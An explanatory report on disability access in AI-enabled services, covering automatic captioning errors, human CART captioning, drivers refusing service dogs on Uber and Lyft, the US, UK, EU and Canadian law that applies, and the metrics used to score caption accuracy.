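# Disability access in AI-enabled services: automatic captions, service animals in ride-hailing, and the limits of automated accommodation

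## How automatic captions and ride-hailing apps work, and where they can fail disabled users

Disability access means that a disabled person can use a service on much the same terms as everyone else. For a deaf person in a video meeting, this usually means captions, which are timed on-screen text showing what is said and, ideally, who is speaking and any important sounds. For a blind person ordering a car, it means the driver takes both them and their guide dog. Both services used to depend on people such as captioners and taxi dispatchers, but software now does much of their work. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, writes captions in meeting apps and on a growing share of live television. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft match riders with drivers, charge fees and receive complaints.

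Automatic captions fail when the software produces the wrong word or no word at all. In ride-hailing, the failure is usually a human driver refusing a service dog. The company's software still determines what the driver knew beforehand, whether the cancellation leaves a record that someone could later recognise as a refusal, who pays, and where the complaint goes.

Much of the detail on refused rides comes from the complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2025) and from a similar suit against Lyft, announced in *Justice Department Sues Lyft for Denying Rides to Passengers with Service Dogs* (2026). The incidents below from these suits are allegations. Uber says it takes "decisive action" on confirmed violations, up to permanently closing a driver's account (Claims Journal, 2025). Lyft disagrees with the allegations and told ABC News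 that drivers who break its service-animal policy face "serious consequences" (*DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities*, 2026).

### From speech to captions

Automatic captioning starts with a microphone, and no later step can reliably restore a word that the microphone missed. A laptop in the middle of a conference table picks up the projector fan more clearly than a person by the door. When two people talk at once, the software receives their voices as a single mixed signal. This is less of a problem on video calls, because each participant normally has their own microphone.

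The software then recognises words by cutting the sound into short slices and computing which words most probably produced them, using patterns from many hours of transcribed speech. It therefore does best on speech that resembles its training material. Accuracy is high for General American English, according to *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), but noise, specialised vocabulary or a speaker's accent can lower it significantly, particularly in languages with less training data. McDonnell, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Social, Environmental, and Technical*, a study of captioning in small groups, that accuracy can also be lower for deaf speakers. So when a deaf person speaks in a meeting, the captions can garble both what they say and what their colleagues say to them. Adapting the software to one person's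 voice as they talk can reduce the errors, as the research system *EvolveCaptions* (2025) does.

Recognition errors are hard to spot from the text alone because ASR tends to replace what was said with real, correctly spelled words. If a doctor says "hypotension" and the caption reads "hypertension", the sentence still looks fine. An unusual surname may come out as two ordinary words that sound like it. A hearing colleague notices the mismatch straight away, but a deaf reader may have nothing to compare the text with.

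The software then has to add punctuation and, in better systems, speaker labels. It infers punctuation from pauses and wording, and often needs the next few words to tell where a sentence ended. Without punctuation and labels, a short exchange such as "Are we cutting the budget? No. We're waiting until March" can read as one person's muddled statement. The usual accuracy score, word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken), doesn't measure punctuation or speaker labels, as Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, a study of live television captions from Gallaudet University. It also leaves out sounds such as laughter, alarms, music and a knock at the door. A recogniser built to output words drops these sounds unless the developer adds a separate component to detect them.

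The last step is displaying the captions, where the main problem is delay. Thompson and colleagues used an average delay of two seconds to imitate typical live ASR with proper punctuation. The captions they recorded from American broadcasts typically ran 7 to 12 seconds behind the sound. In ten seconds, a news programme can move on to another story while the captions are still finishing the last one, and someone reading captions in a conversation can miss the moment to answer. Many deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers are reading and watching the picture at the same time, so a late or wrong caption is a bigger problem for them than for someone who is half listening. Poorly placed captions can also cover the score in a football match or the figures on a slide.

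### What a human captioner does differently

Communication Access Realtime Translation (CART) is live captioning by a trained person, who may work in the room or remotely. Many captioners type on a stenotype, a court reporter's machine that writes a whole syllable or word when several keys are pressed together. Others are re-speakers (also called voice writers), who listen to the speech and repeat it into automatic speech recognition (ASR) software. The re-speaker handles the accents and background noise, so the software only has to process one familiar voice in a quiet place.

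Human captioners can ask for a list of names before the meeting, write "[laughter]", mark a change of speaker, or interrupt to say that nobody can hear the person at the back. Understanding the conversation also helps them choose between words that sound alike. They still mishear, paraphrase, get tired and fall behind. Software may even be faster, since most of the slow broadcast captions in the Gallaudet recordings were probably made by humans, although the team could not confirm this.

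CART's bigger drawbacks are its price and the notice it requires. McDonnell and colleagues reported in 2021 that it cost $60 to $200 an hour and had to be booked in advance. At those rates, captioning a two-hour weekly meeting for 50 weeks would cost $6,000 to $20,000. Nobody can book a captioner for a chat in the corridor or a meeting that starts in five minutes. ASR costs almost nothing per extra hour and is available immediately, which explains much of its spread.

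### Service animals, pets and emotional support animals

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination, a service animal is a dog of any breed or size that is trained to perform a task directly related to a person's disability. Such tasks include guiding a blind person and retrieving objects for someone in a wheelchair. Pets are not service animals under the ADA, and neither are emotional support animals, because comforting an owner simply by being there is not a task. The distinction depends on the dog's training rather than the owner's diagnosis. According to the government's guidance page *Service Animals*, a dog trained to sense an oncoming anxiety attack and take a specific action to lessen it is a service animal, but a dog that merely calms the same person is not.

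The law requires no certificate, registration or vest for a service animal. If a dog's status is unclear, staff may ask only whether it is a service animal required because of a disability and what task it has been trained to perform. Drivers do not always know this. In San Diego, a driver asked Teresa Speck, a rider with low vision, for her dog's papers. She told him that no national registry exists, but he still refused her, saying that he was allergic to dogs. Uber's *Service Animal and Assistive Device Policy (United States)* allows no exception for allergies, religious objections or a general fear of animals.

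Uber also sells a more expensive ride type called Uber Pet. Several riders in the government's complaint say drivers told them to order it for their guide dogs. Some now do, and pay extra to bring a guide dog, which a standard ride should already allow.

### From ride request to complaint

After a rider enters a destination and picks a type of car, Uber's app waits a few seconds to collect a batch of nearby requests and drivers, then pairs them to reduce the average wait, according to the company's *Matching riders with drivers*. Uber's early system immediately gave each rider the closest available driver. In the company's example, the early method leaves one rider waiting two minutes and another nine, while batching gives them four minutes each and cuts the total from 11 minutes to 8. The matching accounts for location, traffic, the type of trip and vehicle, and special cases such as airport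 queues, and it uses AI to convert straight-line distance into a realistic travel time. Uber does not list service animals among the factors.

Uber's *Service animal user guide* says this automation benefits blind riders by reducing "opportunities for unlawful discrimination". That seems right for the match itself, because a driver who doesn't know about the dog can't decline the request over it. But the driver eventually finds out and can still cancel.

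Riders with service animals face a trade-off over when the driver learns about the animal. Many handlers message the driver as soon as the app makes the match. Mary Wilson, who is blind, generally does this so that an unwilling driver will cancel before reaching her, which saves her some time. Jeff Clark, who is also blind, sent such messages in Philadelphia in May 2025, and four drivers in a row cancelled within 17 minutes. If the rider says nothing, the driver may arrive and then leave. In San Francisco, Michael May crossed in front of his Uber with his guide dog, and the driver went past the hotel entrance without stopping. Seconds later, the app showed that the driver had cancelled. Uber and Lyft now offer optional self-identification features that notify the driver automatically. Uber sends the notice when the driver arrives, and Lyft sends it in advance.

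An early cancellation also leaves weaker evidence. Uber's *Am I charged for canceling?* says that riders and drivers can cancel for any reason consistent with its guidelines. In the trip record, a cancellation two minutes after a message about a guide dog may therefore look much like one caused by a traffic jam, unless someone reads the message. Drivers can also give a false reason. The National Federation of the Blind's *Uber, Lyft, and Service Animals* describes drivers who cancelled and then told the company they had a flat tire or needed gas. One Uber driver allegedly told Ryan Honick, who travels with a service dog, that he regularly reported riders with service dogs as absent from the pickup point.

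Drivers can earn money from that last tactic. On Lyft, the driver taps to show arrival, waits for a timer to run out and marks the passenger as a no-show. Lyft then charges the passenger a fee and adds it to the driver's earnings, according to its driver guidance, *Ratings and cancellations*. A driver who cancels can select "Do not charge" if the passenger is not at fault, but that driver may be the one who refused the ride. Uber drivers must wait seven minutes before a no-show fee applies on UberX, the standard service, and 15 minutes on Uber Black.

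A driver can also refuse the dog and leave without cancelling, so the app still shows a ride in progress. In Honolulu, after May told a driver about his dog, the driver stopped on the way and did not cancel, so May could not request another car. In March 2025, a driver in Washington refused the dog of Linda MacLeod, who is blind, as she was leaving a conference that Uber had sponsored. The driver left without cancelling, and when MacLeod cancelled the ride herself, Uber charged her $5. Under Uber's ordinary rules, a rider who cancels after a driver has accepted may owe a fee. That is reasonable when riders change their minds, but here it charges the rider for the driver's refusal. Uber says that it refunds the fee if the rider reports the refusal, though the refund can take up to five business days.

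After a driver cancels, the app may match the rider with the same driver again. Valerie Hyatt, who is deafblind, had two drivers cancel on her in Iowa in November 2022 after she mentioned her service animal. She didn't mention it on her third request, and Uber matched her with a driver who had just cancelled. He was presumably still nearby and free, which would make him a good match on location. When she complained, a representative said Uber would block that driver from future matches with her, so the system could evidently exclude a pairing on request.

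The last stage is the complaint, which an Uber rider makes by opening the trip in the app and choosing the option to report a service animal issue. A specialised support team reviews the case, and Uber decides "in its sole discretion" whether the driver loses access to the platform. Ryan Dour, a blind rider in San Francisco, objects that the company won't tell him the result, and he wants a chance to rebut the driver's account. Riders often receive account credit. Hyatt received $5, and Jason Ludwig received $15 after he missed a flight and spent more than $1,000 on the lost airfare and a rental car.

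The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Uber flags accounts that have received too many credits and generally refuses to give them more. Uber declined to refund Clark for this reason after a lost driver added $13 to his fare. A cap may be a sensible guard against invented complaints, but if Uber counts credits regardless of their cause, the riders whom drivers refuse most often will be among the first to reach it.

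Trip records can also help riders if the company checks them without waiting for a complaint. The Minnesota Department of Human Rights' *Conciliation Agreement and Release of Claims* (2026), Lyft's settlement with a Minnesota rider, requires Lyft to report how many investigations began with a rider and how many the platform opened itself. Lyft denied breaking the law, and the reports are confidential.

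### Built-in access and accommodation on request

Some access is built into a service. Anyone can press the caption button in a meeting app, and the Uber app works with the screen readers on ordinary phones. An accommodation, such as CART for a particular meeting, is something a person asks for. With built-in access, the user doesn't have to disclose a disability, wait for approval or worry about the bill. But everyone gets the same feature, whether or not it is good enough for the occasion.

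Built-in captions can also make it harder to get human captioning (CART). Suppose a deaf employee asks for CART at a weekly meeting. Before automatic captions, refusing would have left the employee with no captions, and the manager would have known it. Now the manager can point to the free caption button, and the employee has to show that it isn't adequate, which is hard for someone who can't hear what the captions left out. The employee also has to complain about a tool that colleagues may regard as a favour. McDonnell and colleagues report opposition among Deaf people to replacing human captioners with ASR. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* likewise treats human CART as essential until automatic captions are reliably accessible. Automatic captions are still useful for a corridor chat, where a captioner was never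 a realistic option and some captions are usually better than none.

Ride-hailing passengers with service dogs shouldn't need a special accommodation, because taking the dog is part of the standard service. In practice, many tell the driver about the dog on every trip and wait to see whether the driver will take them. Other riders do need a small change. Elizabeth Lawrence has to sit in front because her prosthetic leg doesn't bend. She messages each new driver as soon as the app matches them, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice, many have refused, some because they didn't want to move a water bottle off the seat.

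## What disability law requires of services that use automation

Congress passed the ADA in 1990, before automatic meeting captions and ride-hailing apps existed. It places duties on the organisation that provides a service, whatever tools that organisation uses. A hospital must communicate effectively with a deaf patient whether a person or a program writes the captions, and a car service must carry a guide dog whether a dispatcher or an algorithm picks the driver. The details depend on which part of the Act applies. Title I covers employers, Title II covers state and local governments, and Title III covers businesses open to the public and private transport companies.

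### Who chooses the aid

Titles II and III require organisations to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with everyone else. Organisations do this by providing "auxiliary aids and services", the law's term for anything that makes speech available to a deaf person or print available to a blind one. The rule for businesses, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Auxiliary aids and services* (2023), lists interpreters, notetakers, written notes, "real-time computer-aided transcription services", captioning and other effective methods. The Department of Justice's *Title II Regulation Supplement* (2024) has the same list for public bodies.

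Neither list specifies that a human must write the captions. The National Association of the Deaf, an American advocacy organisation, treats "computer-aided transcription services" as an older name for CART. That fits the history, since the computer originally helped a stenographer rather than recognising speech itself. But a business could point to the word "captioning" or to the catch-all, and ASR probably counts as an auxiliary aid. According to *Effective Communication & the ADA*, a legal briefing by Taylor and Weisberg (2015), courts seldom dwell on that question. Most disputes are about whether the organisation had to provide one particular aid.

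Whether a communication aid is effective depends on how the person normally communicates, the nature, length and complexity of the conversation, and the context. The aid must also arrive in time and protect the person's privacy and independence. Captions that appear ten seconds late may not meet the timing requirement in a quick conversation. A clinic that sends consultation audio to an outside captioning company has to consider privacy, although a remote human captioner also hears the consultation.

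Public bodies and businesses must give different weight to a disabled person's choice of aid. The Title II rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires a public body to give "primary consideration" to what the person requests. The Justice Department has long interpreted this as requiring the body to honour that choice unless it can show that another aid would be effective or that a legal defence applies. In *Chisolm v. McManimon*, a detention centre that had not given a deaf inmate a sign language interpreter argued that its alternatives were equally effective. The court said this argument conflicted with the duty to honour the inmate's choice.

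A business should consult the person where possible, but it makes the final decision on how to communicate, provided that its method "results in effective communication". That condition considerably limits its choice. Taylor and Weisberg describe a restaurant chain that had staff read the menu aloud to blind customers instead of printing it in large type. Reading aloud was probably a lawful choice, but one customer could still pursue her claim because she had evidence that impatient staff left out prices and parts of the menu.

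In *Argenyi v. Creighton University*, a medical student with hearing loss asked for CART in lectures. The university first offered only an FM system, which sends the speaker's voice to a receiver, and later added note-taking. He told the university that he could not follow lectures with the FM system and was getting headaches. He borrowed more than $100,000 to pay for his own support. The federal appeals court held that the test was whether he had an equal opportunity to gain the same benefit as other students, and that he did not have to prove the university had "effectively excluded" him. The court also gave weight to his account of what worked. A jury later found in his favour.

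A deaf student can follow part of a lecture with poor automatic captions, and may even pass the course. That would defeat the student's claim if the law required proof of total exclusion, but the *Argenyi* test compares what the student got from the lecture with what hearing students got from it.

### When cost is a defence

An organisation can refuse an aid that would cause an "undue burden", which the Title III rule defines as "significant difficulty or expense". It can also refuse one that would fundamentally alter the service. In either case, it must prove its defence. Whether a burden is undue for a business depends partly on the resources of the site and, where relevant, those of its parent company. A public body must consider all the resources available for the service, and its head or a deputy must put the reasons in writing.

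A successful defence does not end the duty. If CART is too expensive for a small theatre company's rehearsal workshop, the company must provide another aid, if one exists, that gives the deaf participant as much access as possible. Automatic captions could be a sensible fallback. The company must not charge the participant for the aid.

The low price of automatic captions does not make human captioning an undue burden. The defence depends on whether the organisation can afford the effective aid, even if a free but ineffective one exists. Where both would be effective, a business may choose the free one and does not need the defence.

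### A deaf patient asks for a human captioner

Suppose a deaf woman who reads English fluently has an hour-long appointment with a cancer specialist to choose between two treatments. The clinic offers her a tablet running automatic speech recognition (ASR), but she asks for live captions from a human captioner (CART).

If a county runs a clinic, Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act applies, and the clinic must give primary consideration to the communication aid a disabled patient requests. If the clinic is private, Title III would normally leave the decision to the clinic, as it would to a shop or a gym. But most American health providers take federal money through Medicare or Medicaid, and the regulations under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act apply the Title II communication standards to them. Private clinics that take this money must therefore give the patient's request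 primary consideration too.

HRSA, the federal agency that funds community health centres, repeats the ADA's factors in its guidance for health providers: the patient's method of communication, the nature, length and complexity of the exchange, and the context. Here the appointment is long, the vocabulary is technical and the decision is serious. The patient may also be unable to tell when the software has replaced one drug name with another.

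The clinic can reasonably reply that the room is quiet, the doctor has a good microphone, only two people are talking, and the doctor can type out the names of the drugs. If the patient could follow and question the doctor as well as a hearing patient could, the clinic would have a good case that its captions were effective. She has no right to reject them merely because software wrote them. But the clinic needs some reason to believe they will work with this doctor's voice and vocabulary, and an advertised accuracy rate for general English is weak evidence. If she used the same tablet at her last appointment and lost track of the conversation, her account is better evidence.

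McDonnell and colleagues reported that CART costs $60 to $200 an hour, a price unlikely to excuse the clinic from providing it. The clinic might lose money on this appointment, but the legal test covers its resources as a whole. If no captioner is free that day, a remote one may be, or the clinic could move the appointment if waiting is medically safe. In an emergency, it may have to start with automatic captions and written notes while it looks for something better.

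On these facts, the clinic should book the captioner. It probably wouldn't need to if the patient were only arranging her next visit at the front desk, where automatic captions or a pen and paper might be enough. If her first language were American Sign Language and she found written English difficult, she would need an interpreter, because even perfect captions could be hard for her to follow.

### Job applicants and employees

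Title I applies to employers with at least 15 employees. They must make reasonable accommodations for the known limitations of a qualified applicant or employee, unless this would cause "undue hardship", the employment version of undue burden. The employer and the employee should work out the accommodation together. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title I, advises employers to give primary consideration to the employee's preference, but lets employers choose among effective options, including a cheaper one.

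An employer may respond to a request for CART (live captioning by a trained person) at a weekly meeting by offering automatic captions instead, but only if they let the employee take part in the meeting. A rough transcript read an hour later does not allow that. The employer may also need to provide different accommodations for different meetings, since automatic captions that work on a one-to-one video call can fail when eight people talk across a conference table.

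Under a separate provision of Title I, employers must choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skills they want to measure, not an applicant's impaired hearing or speech, unless hearing or speech is the skill being tested. Some employers use software to transcribe and score video interviews. If the software mistranscribes a deaf applicant's speech, the score may partly reflect transcription errors. An employer can still be liable if it bought the software from another company, because Title I also covers discrimination through contracts.

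### Captions on government websites and apps

In April 2024 the Justice Department added a technical standard to Title II for the websites and mobile apps of state and local governments. It adopted version 2.1, level AA, of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard that requires captions for both live video and recorded video with sound. WCAG defines captions as including speech and any other sounds needed to understand the content, so a transcript of the words alone is not always enough.

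The rule covers content that a government provides through a contractor. It still applies when a city streams council meetings on a commercial platform or a public university licenses its course videos. Some content is exempt, including archived material that the public body keeps only for reference, research or record-keeping and does not alter.

Governments with a population of 50,000 or more were due to comply in April 2026. Four days before the deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed it to April 26, 2027. Smaller governments, and special districts such as a water authority, now have until April 26, 2028. The department's guidance page *State and Local Governments* (2026), updated in July, gives the same dates. A law firm summary by Jenkins and Vu (2026) reports that a parallel rule's deadline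 also moved, from May 11, 2026 to May 11, 2027, for organisations with 15 or more employees that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services.

The Department of Justice gave several reasons for the delay, including a shortage of staff and money, the risk of lawsuits and disappointment with technology. It had expected better tools by 2026, but concluded that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". It also pointed out that governments were using generative AI to produce more content, some of it inaccessible. It cited a 2024 survey of American counties in which 60% of respondents reported using generative AI at least monthly.

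That argument seems stronger for some content than for captions. A member of Congress had complained to the department about scientific and mathematical material, which is hard to convert for screen readers. Captioning a recorded council meeting is a more familiar job. A city can pay a captioner or have someone correct an automatic transcript, so the obstacle is mainly money and staff time.

Opponents of the delay object that the rule already allowed for those limits. A disability organisation wrote to the White House's Office of Management and Budget that the rule had been under consideration for 14 years, and separately told the department that no government has to take a step that would cause an undue burden. The department answered that governments would still have to spend time and money preparing that defence. It conceded that disabled people may meanwhile have to request accessible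 versions of some documents and wait for them.

The National Federation of the Blind has sued over both postponements. According to Jenkins and Vu, it argues that the departments had no good cause to skip the usual public comment period before changing the dates, and that the Justice Department did not seriously consider the effect on disabled people. The postponement leaves the older duty of effective communication in place, so a deaf resident can ask now for captions at next week's council meeting.

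Private businesses have no equivalent technical rule. The Justice Department's Title III regulations require effective communication but do not adopt WCAG, so the general test described above applies to a business's video captions.

### Television captions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates television captions, and its rules are the most detailed American description of a good caption. The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014) reports that hundreds of viewers and other commenters had told the agency about garbled, late or incomplete captions. The agency concluded that the market alone had not given every company enough reason to improve its captions, and it adopted four standards.

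To count as accurate, captions must match the speech in its original language and order, with correct spelling, punctuation, tense and numbers. They may paraphrase only when time requires it. They must also identify speakers and convey music, sound effects and audience reactions, as far as the programme allows. ASR output that gets every word right but never identifies speakers could therefore fail the accuracy requirement.

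Synchronicity means captions start and stop at about the same time as the speech and stay on the screen long enough to read. Completeness means they run for the whole programme. Placement means they do not overlap each other, run off the screen, or cover important parts of the picture, such as faces and weather warnings.

The FCC applies these standards less strictly to live programmes. Under the current text of the rule in the eCFR, the agency considers how understandable the programme was, how far the errors kept viewers from following it, and whether the programmer did what was technically feasible to limit delay. The rule sets no maximum delay in seconds, so the lag of 7 to 12 seconds that Thompson and colleagues recorded on American broadcasts is not automatically a violation. It could become one if it stopped viewers from following the programme and the broadcaster could have reduced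 it. The agency also excuses trivial errors in any programme, after considering their cause, whether they continued and how quickly the company fixed them.

Viewers cannot sue under the FCC's captioning rules, which only the FCC can enforce. A viewer has 60 days after a problem to complain to the FCC or to the company distributing the programme. The distributor must then investigate and normally has 30 days to reply. If the FCC finds a pattern of captioning problems, it can require a written plan and spot checks, and later impose fines. This process suits problems that recur across a channel but does little for someone who has just missed part of an emergency broadcast.

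Programmes shown on television with captions must have captions of at least the same quality online. The four standards do not cover ordinary video meetings or lectures that a college makes only for its website.

### Accuracy thresholds and automatic tools

None of these American caption rules sets a binding accuracy percentage. The ADA regulations use the word "effective", WCAG requires captions without stating an error rate, and the FCC describes its standards as "non-quantitative".

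The FCC's rules use 99% accuracy in an example, which may be why people sometimes mistake it for a legal minimum. The example is in the voluntary best practices for companies that caption live television. Under these practices, companies calculate accuracy by subtracting errors from the total number of words, so 70 errors in 7,000 words gives 99%. Each company sets its own minimum, which does not have to be 99%.

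A legally binding accuracy threshold for captions would let a university test a product before buying it, and a deaf student would not have to prove from scratch that the captions were bad. But a single percentage is a poor measure of whether communication is effective. At 150 words a minute, an hour-long medical consultation contains 9,000 words, so captions that were 99% accurate would still contain 90 errors. Most might be harmless, but one might give the wrong dose of a drug. An organisation could also use the threshold to justify refusing a human captioner once its software had passed, even if the software did badly with a particular speaker.

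The same rules do not prohibit automatic captions or impose special conditions on them. For signing, however, the Title II and Title III regulations require a "qualified" interpreter, meaning someone who can interpret accurately and impartially and use any specialised vocabulary. They also set detailed conditions for interpreting by video link, including a fast connection, a picture large enough to show the interpreter's hands and fingers, and staff training. The regulations do not define a qualified captioner, and a hospital that buys automatic captions has no similar list of conditions to check them against, although they can fail in just as many ways.

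Some of the FCC's best practices are plainly written for human captioners, such as having several telephone lines, preparing for each programme and keeping up with current events. A company running ASR could do something similar by loading guests' names into the software's vocabulary and having someone monitor the output, but the standards themselves apply in the same way to human and automatic captioning. The FCC has addressed automatic captions more directly in separate decisions about telephone calls.

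For people with limited English, the 2024 federal health care regulations under section 1557 require a qualified human translator to check a machine translation when, for example, accuracy is essential or the text is critical to a patient's rights. Regulators could set a similar condition for medical captions on recorded video, where someone can correct the text before a patient sees it. The condition would be harder to apply to a live conversation.

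### The duty to carry a passenger

The main statute for ride-hailing is 42 U.S.C. § 12184, part of Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bans disability discrimination by private companies "primarily engaged in the business of transporting people". Uber and Lyft have argued that it does not cover them because they are technology companies, but courts have largely disagreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026).

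Under the Transportation Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transportation Services for Individuals with Disabilities (ADA)* (2024), a company "operates" a transport service even when someone else provides the rides under a contract or other arrangement with it. This definition matters for a business whose drivers are independent contractors. According to FindLaw's *Private entities providing taxi service*, a taxi service may not refuse a disabled person who can use an ordinary car, refuse to help stow a wheelchair or other mobility device, or charge more for carrying the person and their equipment.

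Another provision, also reproduced by FindLaw, bans transport services in general from imposing special charges on disabled passengers. According to the Transportation Department's commentary, available on the reference site Corada, a shuttle that charges most people $20 to reach the airport may not charge a disabled passenger $40. Charging extra to carry a service animal breaks the same rule. A driver who tells a blind passenger to order the more expensive Uber Pet is therefore asking for a payment that the passenger does not owe. This is true even if Uber Pet is sold as a different product, as long as the passenger only needs an ordinary ride with a guide dog.

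The ban on extra charges for disabled people also covers fees that software adds automatically. If a driver refuses a rider's service dog and the app then bills the rider as a no-show, the rider pays because of the refusal, even though nobody at the company decided to charge disabled people more.

A transport company must also make reasonable modifications to its ordinary policies when a disabled person needs them. Examples would be letting Elizabeth Lawrence sit in front because her prosthetic leg doesn't bend, or waiving a waiting charge for someone who needs four minutes to walk to the car. The company can refuse a change that would fundamentally alter its service. A rider could not require a driver to come indoors and help them dress, because that would turn a car ride into personal care. The ADA also does not require a company to buy wheelchair-accessible cars.

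### Service animals, allergies and fear

The Transportation Department requires transport providers to let service animals accompany disabled people in their vehicles, according to the National Rural Transit Assistance Program's *Service Animals*. According to the department's commentary on Corada, this "always" applies, in both public and private vehicles.

The Transportation Department also defines service animals more broadly than the Justice Department does. Its definition covers a guide dog, signal dog "or other animal" trained to help a disabled person, while the Justice Department's covers only dogs. This makes no difference for most riders, but it could matter to someone with a trained miniature horse small enough to fit in the car.

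A driver should not ask the two permitted questions, about the dog's status and its task, if the answer is obvious, as when a dog is guiding a blind person to the car. The driver may never ask about the disability itself. A rider does not have to warn the driver about the dog or sit in a particular place, according to the ADA National Network, a federally funded information service. Many handlers message the driver in advance anyway, as a precaution.

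A driver may refuse a dog that is out of control if its handler does not correct it, or one that is not housebroken. These exceptions depend on the particular dog's behavior, so a driver cannot refuse a calm guide dog because another passenger's dog once bit the upholstery. If the dog causes damage, the company may charge its handler as it would any other passenger, but it cannot add a routine cleaning fee for dog hair.

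Under the Justice Department's service-animal guidance, allergies and fear of dogs are not valid reasons to refuse someone with a service animal. Drivers could easily claim such an exception, and riders would find it almost impossible to check. A blind person might then have to try several drivers before finding one who did not object. The Transportation Department does recognise a "direct threat" to health or safety as a reason to refuse, but this means a significant risk that no change of policy or practice can remove, so sneezing or discomfort would not qualify.

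A driver with a dangerous allergy is a harder case, because the driver may also have a disability and should not drive while struggling to breathe. But the company still owes the passenger a ride. A taxi dispatcher could send another car at once, and a matching system could in principle avoid pairing that driver with riders who choose to disclose a service dog. The company could not make riders disclose, since the law does not require notice. It would also need to check claims of severe allergy, or drivers would soon use false claims to avoid service dogs, which the rule now prevents.

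### Britain, the European Union and Canada

Britain handles drivers' allergies to dogs through its licensing system. Under the Equality Act 2010, drivers of taxis and private hire vehicles must carry a disabled passenger's assistance dog at no extra charge, and a private hire operator may not refuse a booking because of the dog. A driver with a medical reason can apply to the licensing authority for an exemption certificate and must display the exemption notice in the vehicle. A driver who refuses the dog without an exemption commits a criminal offence and can be fined up to £1,000. The system allows for real allergies without letting drivers decide at the roadside whether to take the dog. An exempt driver may still arrive, leaving the passenger to find another car, unless the operator uses its records to send someone else.

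The Equality Act requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments, including providing auxiliary aids such as captions. Providers must plan for disabled customers in general rather than wait for one to complain. As in the United States, text on a screen does not always satisfy the duty. In *Rowley v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (2021), the High Court in England held that the government had broken the law by broadcasting two Covid briefings without a sign language interpreter, even though they had subtitles. The claimant was a deaf woman for whom written English was not an adequate substitute for signing.

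The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive that member states implement through their own laws, has applied since June 28, 2025. It covers listed products and services such as smartphones, banking, online shopping, telephone and messaging services, and access to audiovisual media. Media services must transmit subtitles with adequate quality and in sync with the sound and picture. This requirement helps when an app drops or delays subtitles, but it does not set a maximum error rate for the person or program that writes them. Communication services that offer voice calls must also provide real-time text, which lets people read each other's words as they type and is a different feature from automatic captions of speech.

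A ride-hailing app may come under the European Accessibility Act's rules for online shopping, so a blind customer should be able to use its booking screens. The Act does not require drivers to accept service dogs, which is left to national law. It also exempts very small service businesses, and it excuses others from changes that would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally alter the service. Some service contracts that began before June 2025 can continue unchanged for up to five years.

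Canada has a general duty to accommodate disabled people up to the point of "undue hardship". Federal human rights law covers banks, airlines and broadcasters, while provincial codes cover most shops, employers and local car services. The Canadian Human Rights Act counts only health, safety and cost as hardship, so customers' dislike of dogs would not count. Services must offer a reasonable accommodation, but not necessarily the one the person prefers. Health care is also subject to a constitutional duty. In *Eldridge v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had to fund sign language interpreters where deaf patients needed them for effective communication in medical care.

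Canada's broadcasting regulator requires live English-language television captions to reach an accuracy score of 98 on a scale that weights errors by seriousness, so a wrong casualty figure lowers the score more than a missing "um". The requirement applies only to television, and a deaf patient in Toronto who receives automatic captions from a clinic has to rely on the general duty to accommodate.

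## Measurements of caption accuracy

To measure captions, testers first write out exactly what the speaker said. They then line up the software's text against this reference transcript, word by word, and count the differences to calculate the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra one. A lower word error rate (WER) is better, and a very bad caption can score more than 100%. If someone says "Hello" and the caption reads "Hi Ho", the two errors for one spoken word give a WER of 200%.

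The sentence "the doctor says do not take this with food" has nine words. A caption that omits "the" has one deletion, so its word error rate (WER) is 1/9, or about 11%. A caption that omits "not" has the same WER, but the patient reads the opposite of the doctor's advice.

The score also depends on what testers count as a difference. Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, give the example of a speaker who says that an answer "is not forty two", which the software writes as "isn't 42". If every difference in spelling, punctuation and number style counts, the full sentence has a WER of 67%. If a program first converts both versions to the same style, the WER is 0%. Across all their recordings, this clean-up cut the average WER from 21.8% to 10.2%. Some clean-up is sensible, since "42" doesn't mislead readers. But it also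 hides missing punctuation, and the FCC's caption standards require punctuation. Error rates from two studies are also hard to compare unless both teams cleaned up the text in the same way.

### Weighting errors by meaning

Several other metrics penalise more damaging errors more heavily. Researchers developed the NER model for live television subtitles produced by re-speakers. Britain adopted it, and Canada's required score of 98 is based on a modified version. A human scorer counts a serious error in full, a standard one as half and a minor one as a quarter, then subtracts the total from the number of words and expresses the result as a percentage of that number. With nine words as the base, losing "the" from the doctor's sentence would give about 97%, and losing "not" would give about 89%.

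MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), the report of a working group on captioned telephones, describes another metric, VIME, which sorts errors into visible, invisible, minor and essential. A missing "the" is a minor error. Dropping "not" from "the doctor says do not take this with food" is an invisible error, because the sentence still makes sense and the reader has no reason to doubt it. Essential errors replace a detail with another of the same kind, such as one phone number with another. VIME does not determine how much each category should count.

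Automatic-Caption Evaluation (ACE) uses a language model, rather than a human judge for each error, to estimate how predictable a spoken word is from its context and how far the caption's word is from it in meaning. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-point scale for medical conversations. Annotators compare what a patient said with the transcript and decide whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact would be minimal or significant.

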